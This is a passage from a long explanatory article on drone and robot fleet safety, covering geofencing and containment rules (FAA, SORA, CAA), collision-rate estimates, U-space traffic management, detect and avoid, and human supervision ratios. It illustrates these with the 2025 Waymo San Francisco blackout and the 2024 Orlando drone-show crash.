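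A stricter "special" restriction would cover sensitive federal sites and others that a federal security agency or, in some cases, the FAA sponsored. Outside operators would need permission from both the responsible agency and the FAA.

Neither kind of restriction would physically stop a drone or give site owners new power to intercept one. The FAA calls the restriction a "virtual no trespassing sign" and concedes that it may not deter people who mean harm. Manufacturers could load the published zones into their geofences, but the proposal would not require them to.

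The NPPA feared lasting closures that would obstruct reporting, and asked for expiry dates and ways to challenge a restriction. The five-year limit and public comment period partly address these concerns, and a journalist with a Part 107 certificate could enter a restricted area. But a photographer filming a chemical fire needs to hover, which conflicts with the requirement to cross in the shortest practicable time. The FAA asked whether its wording left enough room for flights that do more than pass through.

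The American Association of Port Authorities wanted wider zones, with more flexibility than strict property lines allow, according to its *Ports Call for More Authority to Restrict Drones*. If a zone ends at the fence, a drone flying at 20 metres per second just outside it can reach a fuel tank 100 metres inside in five seconds. Comments closed on 6 July 2026, and the restrictions still appear to be only a proposal.

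### Lost contact and forced landings

If the geofence fails or the drone loses contact, the operator's contingency plan applies. Slides from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2023) list the usual first steps as returning home, switching to manual control or landing at a site chosen in advance. If these do not restore control, the emergency steps are to land as soon as possible or activate flight termination.

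A drone that loses its control link can return home, land at once or hover, but each response has a weakness. Returning home requires a reliable position, a clear route and enough battery. Landing at once requires much less, but the drone may come down on a motorway. Hovering gives the link time to recover but drains the battery. Large numbers of drones add another problem, because the failure of one mobile-phone mast can cut off every drone that depends on it. At a Wing site with 24 aircraft in the air, all 24 might then head for the same pads. The operator can reduce the danger by giving the drones different heights, waiting times and landing places.

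A flight termination system cuts the motors and may open a parachute. It can fail to activate when it should, or activate by mistake and bring down a working drone.

The battery is the one limit on range that a software error cannot extend, but in practice it is a loose limit. A drone that flies at 20 metres per second for 25 minutes can go 30 kilometres in still air. The operator could give the drone only enough energy for the planned trip, but it would then have no reserve for a headwind or a blocked landing pad.

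### The European containment test

SORA, the European risk method, requires operators to show that these layers adequately protect people nearby. *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024), from JARUS, the international group of regulators behind the method, starts with the space in which the drone will fly and adds a margin for contingency manoeuvres. Together these form the operational volume. A ground risk buffer surrounds this volume and is usually at least as wide as the volume is high, so a drone with a ceiling of 120 metres would need at least 120 metres of buffer.

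The adjacent area lies beyond the buffer and is where a runaway drone might crash. It extends as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. For a top speed of 30 metres per second, that is 5.4 kilometres. The drone with a 30-kilometre range could fly well beyond this distance, so the method covers the most likely crash sites but not all possible ones.

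The operator then works out the average population density of the adjacent area and looks for large outdoor crowds within a kilometre of the operational volume. The next table gives the containment level that JARUS requires for a drone up to 3 metres across, flying at up to 35 metres per second, where buildings do not count as shelter. The assurance levels in the table are the six that SORA uses to classify the whole operation.

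| Assurance level | Under 500 people per km² | Under 5,000 | Under 50,000 | No upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | Low | Medium | High | Not allowed |
| III | Low | Low | Medium | Not allowed |
| IV | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| V and VI | Low | Low | Low | Low |

"Not allowed" means the operator cannot fly there in the specific category. The first two density columns apply where any outdoor gathering within a kilometre has fewer than 40,000 people, and the third applies where gatherings have up to 400,000.

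The containment requirement rises from left to right because more people live where the drone might come down. It decreases from top to bottom because a better-proven operation should lose control less often. In guidance for an earlier version of SORA, Traficom, the Finnish transport regulator, assumes that an operation loses control less than once in 100 flight hours at level II and less than once in 10,000 at level IV. After a loss of control, a drone flies away only if it doesn't crash near its planned route and the containment measures fail.

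The British version of the method, CAA's *COR*, sets out the requirements for each containment level. At the low level, the operator must show that no single failure likely to occur in the drone's lifetime would take it out of the operational volume, or that the drone would leave the volume less than once in 1,000 flight hours. If the drone does leave, the flight must end immediately. The medium level adds that no single failure in the drone or an outside system it depends on may carry it beyond the buffer. The operator must also demonstrate the procedure for ending the flight, by a flight test or a validated simulation. The high level cuts the permitted rate of leaving the volume to once in 10,000 hours and adds continuing checks by the regulator.

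These limits are rates, like SORA's target for deaths. A fleet of 100 drones that each fly 1,000 hours a year could therefore leave its operational volume almost 100 times a year and still meet the low standard. Most of those flights should end in the buffer, provided the measures for ending them work nearly every time.

Dutch operators think the assumed rates are far too pessimistic. *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025), by their trade association, DCRO, drew on members' records going back to 2011 and a statement from DJI. It put the true rate at around one flyaway per 100,000 flight hours, a hundredth of the figure in the JARUS guidelines. At that rate, a drone from the fleet of 100 would leave its permitted volume about once a year. The association has an interest in lighter rules, and operators may not record every short excursion. It has also asked for compulsory, uniform safety statistics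 across the EU, which would show whether its estimate is right.

According to Unmanned Airspace, the association also argues that a termination system can make a drone less safe, because the system is more likely to fail than the drone is to escape. Whether it does depends on the population density inside the permitted area compared with outside it. Suppose a drone would escape once in 100,000 hours, and a termination system prevents this but brings down a healthy drone ten times in the same period. If the density is the same inside and outside, the system replaces one crash with ten. If the drone flies over fields beside a city with 100 times the population density, the ten crashes in the fields endanger a tenth as many people as the one in the city. Termination systems therefore suit a survey drone on the edge of town better than a delivery drone over evenly populated suburbs.

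### Layers that fail together

The medium level's rule on single failures exists because two layers help much less if one fault can disable both. Suppose a geofence and a termination system each fail once in every 100 times that a drone heads for the boundary. If they fail independently, both fail once in every 10,000 times (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

Now suppose that both take their position from the same satellite signal. Let *c* be the chance that a bad signal disables both, and *q* the chance that either one fails for reasons of its own when the signal is good. The chance that both fail is

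*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*²

If the signal causes 90% of each layer's failures, *c* is 0.009 and *q* is about 0.001. Both layers then fail together about once in 111 times, so the second layer adds almost no protection. Even if the signal causes only 10% of the failures, both layers fail together about once in 925 times, more than ten times as often as independent layers would.

Many layers of control depend on the GPS signal. Without another source of position, a spoofed drone can fly past its geofence, return to the wrong home point and fail to trigger a termination system that activates when it crosses a set boundary. Its Remote ID may also broadcast the false position. Adding a receiver for Galileo, the European satellite system, gives limited protection because Galileo and GPS share their main civilian frequency, so one jammer can block both.

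The CAA accepts several solutions, including an independent termination system, a second flight-control system for emergencies, a tether, and a monitor that acts when a critical function such as navigation fails. The monitor would detect jamming more reliably than spoofing, since a spoofed receiver may appear to be working normally. Operators must also consider outside hazards, such as lightning, ice and radio interference, that could disable two systems the designer assumed were independent.

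Gaps in a map can cause the same problem. Even if two independent receivers give the same correct position, the drone won't be kept out of a prison yard if both readings are checked against a map that omits the prison. In a fleet, every drone will have the same gap in its map.

### Limiting the harm of a crash

When containment fails, safety depends on how much damage the drone can do. The FAA's rules for flights over people, part of Part 107 since 2021, sort small drones into four categories. Category 1 covers drones of up to 0.55 pounds (250 grams) with no exposed rotors that could cut skin. Category 2 drones may be heavier, but any injury they cause must be less severe than one from a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (14.9 joules) of energy on impact. Category 3 raises that threshold to 25 foot-pounds (33.9 joules) but bars flights over open-air crowds. Category 4 drones need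 an airworthiness certificate instead.

The kinetic energy of a moving object is half its mass times the square of its speed. A one-kilogram drone that falls at 15 metres per second therefore has

½ × 1 × 15² = 112.5 joules,

more than seven times the Category 2 threshold. It could still pass, because the test concerns the energy that reaches the person. A drone that strikes a glancing blow, or has arms that fold and a soft shell that crumples, transfers only part of its energy. This one would have to transfer less than about 13 per cent to qualify for Category 2, or 30 per cent for Category 3.

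A parachute makes the Category 2 threshold of 14.9 joules much easier to meet. At 5 metres per second the same drone has 12.5 joules, which is below the threshold even if the person absorbs all of it. Parachutes help less with heavier drones. A 25-kilogram delivery drone coming down at the same speed has about 312 joules, and it would have to slow to about 1.1 metres per second to get below the threshold. SORA also gives credit for softer impacts, but in steps. A measure that cuts the risk to people by about 90 per cent lowers the ground-risk class by one.

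Category 1 has no energy test, although a 250-gram drone flying at 15 metres per second has 28 joules of kinetic energy, nearly twice the Category 2 threshold. The drone's low weight still limits how badly it can injure a person, but it protects an aircraft less because the aircraft's own speed adds to the impact energy. If a plane flying at 70 metres per second hits a hovering 250-gram drone, the drone's energy relative to the plane is about 610 joules.

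## Keeping separate fleets from colliding

Drones that stay inside their permitted areas can still collide, because different operators' areas overlap. A simple formula roughly estimates how often they would come close if nobody coordinated them.

Suppose *N* drones fly at one height in random directions over an area *A*, and count a conflict whenever two of them come within a distance *d* of each other. As one drone moves relative to another at speed *v*, it sweeps out a strip 2*d* wide, which grows by 2*dv* every second. The chance that the other drone lies in the newly swept part is 2*dv* ÷ *A*. Since there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs,

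*conflicts per second = N(N − 1)/2 × 2dv/A*

In an area of 100 square kilometres, with a separation of 50 metres and a relative speed of 20 metres per second, each pair of drones has 2 × 50 × 20 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.00002 conflicts per second, or 0.072 an hour. The last column of the table shows the result if operators divide the drones equally among five heights, far enough apart that drones at different heights never conflict.

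| Drones in the air | Pairs | Conflicts per hour, one height | Conflicts per hour, five heights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 88 | 16 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 356 | 68 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 1,433 | 281 |

If drones collide only when their centres come within a metre of each other, about seven of the 356 conflicts an hour are collisions. If the drones also fly at random heights across a 100-metre band, and must be within half a metre of each other vertically to touch, the rate drops to about one collision every 14 hours, which is still far too many for a city.

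The formula assumes that the drones are evenly spread and do not react to one another. It also takes the relative speed as given. Drones that each fly at 20 metres per second in random directions have an average relative speed of about 25 metres per second, which raises every figure by roughly a quarter.

Operators can reduce the rate further by reserving each height for a range of headings. Two drones flying at 20 metres per second on headings 20 degrees apart have a relative speed of 7 metres per second, compared with 40 if they meet head-on. But every delivery drone has to climb and descend through the other layers. Planned routes lower the rate where they form one-way corridors and raise it where they converge, as they do around a delivery company's launch site.

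A company's software can keep its own drones apart. If one company flies all 100 drones, its software covers every pair. If ten companies fly ten each, 4,500 of the 4,950 pairs, or 91 per cent, consist of drones from different companies, and no single company's software can route both drones.

### From flight plan to landing

The usual method is strategic deconfliction, in which operators compare planned routes before departure so that no two drones or robots are due in the same place at the same time. Suppose a company is sending a drone three kilometres to a customer. Its software plans the flight as a chain of boxes in the air, each with a start and end time, and submits the plan to a service provider, a company that runs traffic-management software.

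The provider has to find out whether anyone else has claimed the same space. Other operators may use different providers, so providers need a common way to exchange plans. The main technical standard for this is F3548, from ASTM International. Under F3548, providers share a directory that records who has a plan in which part of the airspace, but not the details of the plan. The delivery company's provider looks up the area, asks the other providers for their plans there and checks them against its own.

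If nothing overlaps, the provider enters the new plan in the directory. The directory rejects the entry if the provider has not seen the latest version of every relevant plan. Without that check, two providers could accept overlapping flights at the same moment. If the new plan does overlap with another, the company can delay the flight, change its height or reroute it.

After take-off, the provider compares the drone's actual position with its plan, a check called conformance monitoring. If the drone strays from its boxes, its operator gets an alert and other operators nearby get a warning. NASA's *UAS Traffic Management Conflict Management Model* treats this monitoring as part of separation during flight, alongside a service that warns of developing conflicts.

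The size of the boxes strongly affects how many flights fit into the airspace. At 20 metres per second, the three-kilometre flight takes 150 seconds. If the company reserves the whole route for that time plus 15 seconds at each end, each flight blocks the route for three minutes, so only 20 flights an hour can use a shared crossing point. If it divides the route into 300-metre boxes and reserves each for 45 seconds, 80 flights an hour can use the crossing point. The drone then has to keep to its timetable within 15 seconds, which a headwind can easily prevent.

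### Who would run the system in the United States

Along with Part 108, the FAA proposed a new Part 146 to regulate these service providers. The Experimental Aircraft Association, which represents recreational pilots, describes the proposed service as "strictly a drone-to-drone service" in an analysis quoted by General Aviation News (2025). It currently has no link to air traffic control technology, so it addresses conflicts between fleets but not with helicopters.

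An operator could act as its own provider if it met the criteria, according to DRONELIFE. This would save large companies from buying a service they can build themselves. But such a company would also handle its competitors' flight plans and have to tell them promptly when its own drones deviated from theirs. Certification has to test how it does both, because a provider that delays an alert to protect its owner's reputation puts other drones at risk of collision. AUVSI notes that not every operation would have to use a certified provider, though it expects strategic deconfliction to become essential near airports and other sensitive places.

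The main American trial is in the Dallas–Fort Worth area, where the FAA, NASA and drone companies are testing shared traffic management during ordinary business. Companies deliver packages beyond the pilot's sight, often under waivers, and coordinate their plans through traffic services while the agencies collect data. All the companies committed to one interoperability standard. The FAA concluded from this that the industry can largely govern such a system itself.

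The trial supports that conclusion for the companies that took part, but they volunteered and had a strong reason to show the FAA that sharing works while the agency was writing the rule. A company that joins later because the law requires it may be less careful to keep its boxes small, cancel promptly and send honest alerts. The most useful results would be the share of plans that overlapped, how often operators had to change their plans and how often drones left their boxes.

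### U-space in Europe

The European Union made its rules earlier but has had great difficulty putting them into practice. The U-space Regulation (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2026) lets member states designate zones where drones may fly only with the support of U-space services. Four services are mandatory: network identification, geo-awareness, traffic information, and flight authorisation, which includes strategic deconfliction. Crewed aircraft entering a zone must carry a device that makes them electronically visible, according to EASA's *What is a U-space airspace?*

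In January 2026, Europe had three approved service providers and 30 candidate zones, according to DroneXL (2026). The only fully certified zone then operating was at San Salvo in Italy, which opened on 1 January. Butterworth-Hayes (2026) described its first months in *Airspace World 2026*, based on a talk by Alberto Iovino of D-Flight, the zone's service provider.

The zone covers about 307 square kilometres of thinly populated land, and a rectangle in the middle is left out for helicopters. The Italian regulator, the national air navigation company and D-Flight had been developing it since October 2024 for Amazon's delivery drones, which began trials there that December. Amazon withdrew a few days before the zone opened. Eleven other drone companies have since joined. They fly scattered point-to-point trips, and they knew so little about U-space that bringing them in took longer than planned.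 Amazon's withdrawal also undermined the system of charges, which relied on very large numbers of deliveries.

San Salvo has shown that a regulator, a provider and several unrelated companies can run such a system, but has not tested it in dense traffic. If each of the 11 companies had one drone in the air at once, all flying at random at the same height, the formula gives about 1.3 conflicts an hour over the whole zone. Iovino considers U-space better suited to these trips than to a delivery hub, which submits many requests for closely spaced flights. There is also no way to log whether an authorised flight took place, so nobody can calculate a conflict rate per flight from the authorisations.

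Ten EU countries said in a joint paper of 24 November 2026 that no U-space had materialised, according to Kesteloo's *Ten EU States Say Drone Strategy Is 20% Done*. That conflicts with the reports from San Salvo. Perhaps the ten governments did not count San Salvo because it was a single rural zone that had lost its main customer.

The delay has both administrative and technical causes. Autonomy Global's *Accelerating U-Space Implementation*, which summarises a Global UTM Association report, attributes it partly to a staff shortage at EASA, which leads the agency to certify one provider at a time. FLARM's *EASA proposes U-space Light* (2026) argues that reserving airspace is the only service that requires competing providers to stay closely synchronised, and that the regulation made this unnecessarily hard by dividing the job among them. FLARM makes collision-warning devices and would gain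 from a system that relied on them, but the problem it describes is real, and the version check in the ASTM directory exists to deal with it.

EASA has proposed omitting strategic deconfliction, the check before take-off, in quiet areas. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA issues its proposals to introduce a “U-space light” category* (2026) reports that member states could designate "level 1" zones where drones use traffic information to avoid one another in flight. These zones would have to lie outside controlled airspace, cities and complex places such as ports, and below the heights where crewed aircraft normally fly under visual rules. Drones would keep a larger distance from other aircraft to make up for the missing check.

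The agency's survey of 11 member states shows why it wants something simpler. Of 2,486 active drone authorisations, 496 were for flights beyond visual line of sight. Only 89 of those 496 were for economically viable operations, mostly in Germany and Norway.

The conflict formula supports the idea only for very light traffic. The number of conflicts, and so of avoiding manoeuvres, rises in proportion to the separation distance. With a separation of 500 metres, two drones in 100 square kilometres would have to avoid each other about once every 83 minutes, and ten drones would have 32 conflicts an hour. A handful of new drones could therefore make level 1 inadequate for a zone, so EASA would need to specify the density at which strategic deconfliction becomes necessary again.

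The main gap in the proposal is also the required distance, which it leaves undefined. Critics at a consultation in July objected that the proposal did not define "remain well clear", according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA/EC “U-space light” proposal hangs in the balance* (2026). They also complained that they had only a week to review the changes. In September, four industry groups repeated the objection about the missing definition.

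OKDIARIO's *Europa aspira a cinco millones de vuelos de drones diarios para 2030* (2026) reports that European industry wants five million commercial flights beyond visual line of sight a day by 2030. If each lasted 15 minutes, about 52,000 drones would be in the air at any moment. Spread evenly over the EU's roughly 4.2 million square kilometres, they would average little more than one per 100 square kilometres, and level 1 would be enough almost everywhere. But customers live in cities and order at mealtimes, so a few places would need full U-space at the busiest hours.

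### Detect and avoid

Strategic deconfliction compares only the plans it receives, so it cannot account for a drone blown off its route, a hobbyist who filed no plan or, in the American version, a crewed aircraft. If it prevented 95 per cent of the conflicts among 100 randomly flying drones, about 18 conflicts an hour would remain. The second layer is detect and avoid, in which a drone or its operator senses other traffic during flight and manoeuvres away from it.

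By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight, and GAO found that most relied on ADS-B to detect other aircraft. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's satellite-derived position, height and speed at least once a second, and ADS-B In receives those broadcasts. One drone company told GAO that its drones can pick up a broadcasting aircraft a few miles away. If a drone flying at 20 metres per second detects a plane three miles (4.8 kilometres) away, approaching head-on at 60 metres per second, it has about a minute to move out of the way.

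An aircraft that does not broadcast is much harder to detect. Cameras can confuse aircraft with birds, and clouds can obstruct their view. Microphones also pick up wind and road traffic. Ground radar works at night but has a short range and is hard to move with the operation. If a camera first detects the same plane at one kilometre, the drone has 12.5 seconds to avoid it, including the time its software needs to confirm the detection.

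Pilots' groups therefore want drones to carry ADS-B In and at least one other sensor. The second sensor would also help if someone jammed or spoofed GPS, because that would affect both the planned route and the broadcast positions. Drone companies answered that extra equipment makes a drone heavier and so more dangerous in a collision. That is true for a given drone, but the added danger has to be weighed against the collisions the sensor would prevent.

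After a drone detects another aircraft, its software has to choose a manoeuvre, and the right one depends on what the other aircraft will do. In reciprocal avoidance, a common method in robotics, each machine makes half of the necessary course change and relies on the other to make the rest. If two drones approach head-on and need to pass 50 metres apart, each moves 25 metres aside, so neither has to go far off course.

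If only one of the two drones runs this algorithm and the other holds its course, they pass 25 metres apart. The first drone can recalculate and make half of the remaining change, which increases the distance to 37.5 metres. Doing so again increases it to almost 44. But the drones are closer together at each correction, and two drones that detect each other at 200 metres while closing at 40 metres per second have only five seconds for all of them.

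Rules about which way to turn can also conflict. If one company programs its drones to turn right and another programs its drones to turn left, a drone from each company meeting head-on will move to the same side. Each may then correct in the opposite direction, like two people trying to pass in a corridor. Either company could miss this problem even after testing a thousand of its own drones together, because they all turn the same way.

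Conflicting instructions can cause aircraft to collide. Airliners' collision-avoidance systems exchange messages so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. In 2002, two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. One crew followed their system's instruction to descend. The other crew's system told them to climb, but they obeyed a controller who had told them to descend. The aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

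MITRE and the MIT Lincoln Laboratory have developed a version of the airliner system for small drones. It would need a common way for drones to exchange messages, and the leading candidate is a direct radio link between aircraft. FAA officials told GAO that they have no long-term plan for this link because they expect the industry to work out what it needs. Until there is such a link, a drone is safer assuming that an unknown aircraft will not move out of the way and making the whole manoeuvre itself. This wastes some space when both drones do it, and in dense traffic a wide turn may create a new conflict with a third drone, which is a reason to reduce density through strategic deconfliction.

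### When crewed aircraft would have to yield

Small drones now have to give way to all other aircraft. Part 108 would reverse this in much of the low airspace. The FAA would give its drones right of way over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions. The drone would have to yield if:

- the crewed aircraft was broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out or another approved device
- they were in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds busy airports
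- the crewed aircraft was taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- they were over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated kind.

A helicopter without a transmitter, crossing open country at 300 feet, would therefore have to give way to a parcel drone. Drones would have to be able to detect aircraft without transmitters only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas. Elsewhere, the rule would rely on the helicopter pilot to spot the drone.

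Crewed aviation groups objected strongly to the proposed rule. In *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025), the National Agricultural Aviation Association said that many provisions would "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". In its formal comments, AOPA (2025), which represents aircraft owners and pilots, asked the FAA to keep basing right of way on manoeuvrability. Existing rules, for example, give a balloon priority over other kinds of aircraft because it cannot steer, but it usually has no electrical system to power an installed ADS-B transmitter. Under the proposal, a balloon pilot without a portable device would have to yield to a drone, with almost no means of doing so.

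Pilots would also get little help finding the drone. The proposal bars Part 108 drones from transmitting ADS-B Out, and critics called the result a "one-way visibility gap", according to DLA Piper. The FAA has a good reason for the ban, because large numbers of drones could saturate the frequency and hide crewed aircraft from one another. Remote ID, the drone's identity broadcast, is not a dependable substitute. One researcher told GAO that some beacons could be picked up far enough away for a pilot to avoid the drone, while others that also met the FAA's standard had only a fraction of that range.

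The drone industry replies that every aircraft should be made visible. AUVSI welcomed the proposal's emphasis on ADS-B Out and similar devices. In AME's *Joint Industry White Paper*, European drone associations name the lack of such devices in crewed aircraft as one of the main obstacles to large-scale flights. Some commenters said that requiring them on low-flying aircraft was the only workable protection against collisions. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out for crewed aircraft below 500 feet but decided against it because of the cost.

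The industry has a point, because a drone that detects only broadcasting aircraft cannot give way to one that is not broadcasting, whatever the law requires. But the proposal has the same problem, since a pilot who cannot see a drone cannot give way to it. If neither can detect the other, right-of-way rules can assign fault after a collision but cannot prevent it.

The FAA seems to have recognised part of this problem. In 2022 its advisory committee recommended that crewed aircraft without transmitters yield to drones. FAA officials told GAO that the recommendation did not account for the limitations of low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, or of police and defence flights authorised to switch it off, which might be unable to give way. The same objection applies to the FAA's own proposal, except where the proposal makes exceptions.

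A cheap portable beacon would be the best compromise. Each pilot would need only one, whereas relying on cameras or radar would mean buying them for every drone. The strongest objection is that pilots, who were there first, would be paying for the convenience of delivery companies. Drone operators could answer this by paying for the beacons. Some pilots would still refuse because they worry that the authorities could use the broadcasts to track them or enforce noise rules, and sensitive government flights would not broadcast either. Drones would need another sensor wherever many aircraft don't broadcast.

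On 28 January 2026 the FAA reopened the proposal for comments on these questions, with a deadline of 11 February, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Reopens Part 108 BVLOS Comment Period* (2026). It asked which alternative devices already exist, how soon others could reach the American market, whether they can keep the user anonymous and which technical standard should apply. It also asked whether a device should warn the pilot when it stops working. Under the proposal, a pilot whose beacon failed unnoticed would lose the right of way but still expect the drone to yield.

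Even a working beacon may not be detectable from every direction. In 2024 tests of portable ADS-B devices, the mounting point, the device's orientation and the aircraft's structure each weakened the signal, and their effects could multiply.

The GAO report appeared a week after the FAA reopened the comments. It found that the FAA wants all aircraft to share their positions electronically and believes new technology is necessary, because ADS-B does not allow two-way communication between drones and other aircraft. But the FAA had not said who should develop this technology or by when. GAO recommended that it assign clear roles and technical milestones, and the Transportation Department agreed. According to its planning documents, the FAA expects the first parts of the future system around 2035, long after Part 108 flights are due to begin. In October 2026 the agency awarded $12 million for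 19 drone research projects, several of them on detect and avoid, according to AVweb's *FAA Awards $12 Million for BVLOS Drone Research*.

### Priority when the airspace is full

When two operators want the same airspace at the same time, there has to be a rule for who goes first. The EU's U-space rules give priority to special operations, such as police and medical flights, and otherwise handle requests in the order they arrive. PortNews' *Drones no longer need air traffic control clearance* (2026) reports that the port of Rotterdam also confirms drone flights first come, first served, under rules in force since 26 November 2026. Operators there can submit requests until shortly before take-off.

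Giving priority to whichever flight is filed first is simple, and nobody has to judge whether a roof inspection matters more than a pizza delivery. But it favours operators who know their plans early. A surveying company can file next month's flights today, while a restaurant delivery company learns of each flight only when a customer orders.

It also rewards companies for reserving more than they need. Suppose a crossing point can take 60 flights an hour. One company reserves 55 places a week ahead and uses 30. A second company needs 20 places on the day and gets the remaining five. The crossing carries 35 flights and 25 places go unused, even though the second company needed 15 more. At San Salvo, no system records whether an authorised flight took place, so the authorities could not tell from the authorisations alone which company had left places unused.

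One remedy is to decide all requests together at a fixed time before departure. The *QWIRTTA final technical report*, a European study, treats when to decide as a fundamental question for drone traffic management. If providers decide an hour ahead, companies can plan with confidence, but on-demand deliveries are at a disadvantage. Waiting until five minutes before departure puts early and late filers on equal terms, but a company may load a drone and then learn that it cannot leave.

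Regulators could also take future places away from operators who leave too many unused. That requires a log of actual flights, which conformance monitoring could supply at little extra cost. A fee for each reservation would also discourage waste. It should rise with the size of the box and how long the operator holds it, to give companies a reason to plan precisely. However, a rich company could outbid a small one for the busiest hours. A regulator could limit this by setting aside some places for each operator, though this would leave a few empty.

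Emergency flights need priority under any of these systems, and they cause the most trouble when the airspace is nearly full. If a police drone takes a route that other operators have already reserved, drones still on the ground can wait, but those in the air need unreserved airspace to move into. The provider has to keep some space empty even at the busiest times, or be ready to tell some drones to land.

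## Supervising fleets and swarms with few people

Every fleet runs into situations that its software cannot handle alone, such as a blocked landing pad, a dark traffic signal or a robot stuck at a kerb, and a person has to decide what the machine should do. How many machines one person can safely supervise depends on how often the machines need help and how many need it at once.

### How many machines one person can serve

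Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines that one person can keep working. A simple formula estimates it:

*fan-out = time a machine can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes + 1*

If a machine can work alone for 30 minutes and each intervention takes one minute, the fan-out is 30 ÷ 1 + 1 = 31. The supervisor helps each machine in turn, and when the 31st is running again, the first is due for help. The "+ 1" counts the machine the supervisor is currently helping.

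This schedule leaves no slack. If all 31 machines need help at once, the last one waits 30 minutes and the average wait is 15. A pavement robot can usually wait at the kerb that long, but a drone with 20 minutes of battery left cannot. Even without a common cause, requests bunch together by chance. If the time between requests and the length of each intervention vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about four minutes with 31 machines and about a minute and a quarter with 20. An operator that wants requests answered quickly therefore has to keep the number of machines per supervisor well below the fan-out.

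Intervention time also includes the time the supervisor needs to understand the problem. If the supervisor takes 30 seconds to work out what a drone is doing before a one-minute fix, the fan-out falls from 31 to 21.

Part 108 would make an operations supervisor responsible for the safety of all of a company's flights, while flight coordinators would oversee the drones in the air. A delivery company at the permit limit of 100 drones would need four coordinators on duty if each could oversee 31 drones, and five if each could oversee 21.

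Under the current rule, Part 107, a remote pilot may command only one drone at a time unless the FAA waives the limit. Drone light shows receive waivers for many more, and for a show in Orlando in December 2024, one remote pilot commanded 500. One pilot can command that many because the drones follow a script and the pilot does not expect to help them individually. If each drone needed just ten seconds of the pilot's attention, helping all 500 would take 83 minutes. The number of drones in a show is therefore weak evidence of how many delivery drones one coordinator could handle, since delivery drones have to deal with customers' gardens, changing weather and other companies' traffic.

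### The San Francisco power cut

A fleet that has stayed below its fan-out for years can exceed it in one afternoon. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that videos showed several Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

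Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes also ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests. The backlog delayed some answers, which added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

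Even a small daily total could have caused this. If one crossing in 20 led to a request, for example, there would be 350 requests a day, which one person could answer in six hours at a minute each. But if half of them arrived in the same 15 minutes, the company would need 12 people to keep up.

If such a surge lasts, most of a fleet can end up waiting for help, as the fan-out formula shows. Suppose ten people support 1,000 cars, each car drives for two hours between requests, and each request takes a minute. One person can serve 121 cars, so ten people can serve 1,210, more than the whole fleet. Then a blackout makes every car need help after 30 minutes of driving. Each person can now serve only 31 cars, so the ten can keep only 310 going. Once the queue has built up, about 690 cars are standing still at any moment, and each waits more than an hour for help.

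Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small. They are sensible when a car rarely meets a dark signal, but they become harder to manage when many cars send them at once. After the outage, the company began sending the whole fleet an update that gives each car information about regional power cuts so it can cross dark intersections more decisively. Waymo also promised to revise its emergency procedures and keep training first responders. In terms of the formula, the update lengthens the time a car can be left alone, which helps a large fleet more than hiring a few extra people would.

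It also removes a human check in the same conditions that made Waymo want one. Whether that is safe depends on how often the people who answered the requests had overruled the car. If they almost always agreed with it, the check added little but delay. Waymo's account omits that figure, as well as the number of requests, the number of staff and the length of the delays. A regulator would need all four to judge whether the company had enough staff and whether it can now manage with fewer.

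During the outage, Waymo paused its service, directed cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. This kept the cars from adding to the traffic, but it required a working connection to them. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could obstruct the response to an earthquake, flood or fire. Extra staff cannot help a car that has lost its connection, so the car needs a safe action it can complete alone, such as pulling out of the traffic lane before it stops.

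Before a fleet grows, regulators could test what happens when its human supervisors are overwhelmed or don't respond. An operator could simulate one day on which every machine in a district requests help within ten minutes, and another on which nobody answers. The results would show how many machines stop, where, and for how long, which an average response time measured on ordinary days would not.

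### Faults in scripted fleets

The cars in San Francisco stopped because a change in their surroundings affected them all. A common-mode failure can also start in the operator's own data, as it did at the Orlando show.

Sky Elements, a drone-show company, was to fly 500 drones, each weighing about 2.2 pounds (one kilogram), over Lake Eola on 21 December 2024. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the preparations. About five drones would not accept the launch data, so the crew worked on the Wi-Fi connections and had all 500 on the network about five minutes before the scheduled start. They then restarted the whole fleet. The system showed all but two drones as ready, and the crew removed those two.

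But nobody had sent out the launch file with the final flight paths. The drones rose in uneven layers, shifted position as they moved to the first picture, and collided. Someone had also entered the wrong centre point for the show in the software, according to WFTV's *NTSB* (2026), which cites the agency's final report. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that the flight area was shifted 59 feet (18 metres) towards the spectators and that the pilot had not updated the geofence before take-off.

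Sky Elements lost control of 43 drones. One reached 66 miles per hour, then hit a seven-year-old boy at about 45, causing injuries that required open-heart surgery. A one-kilogram drone traveling at 45 miles per hour has about 200 joules of kinetic energy, 13 times the FAA's Category 2 injury threshold, though the boy may have absorbed only part of that energy.

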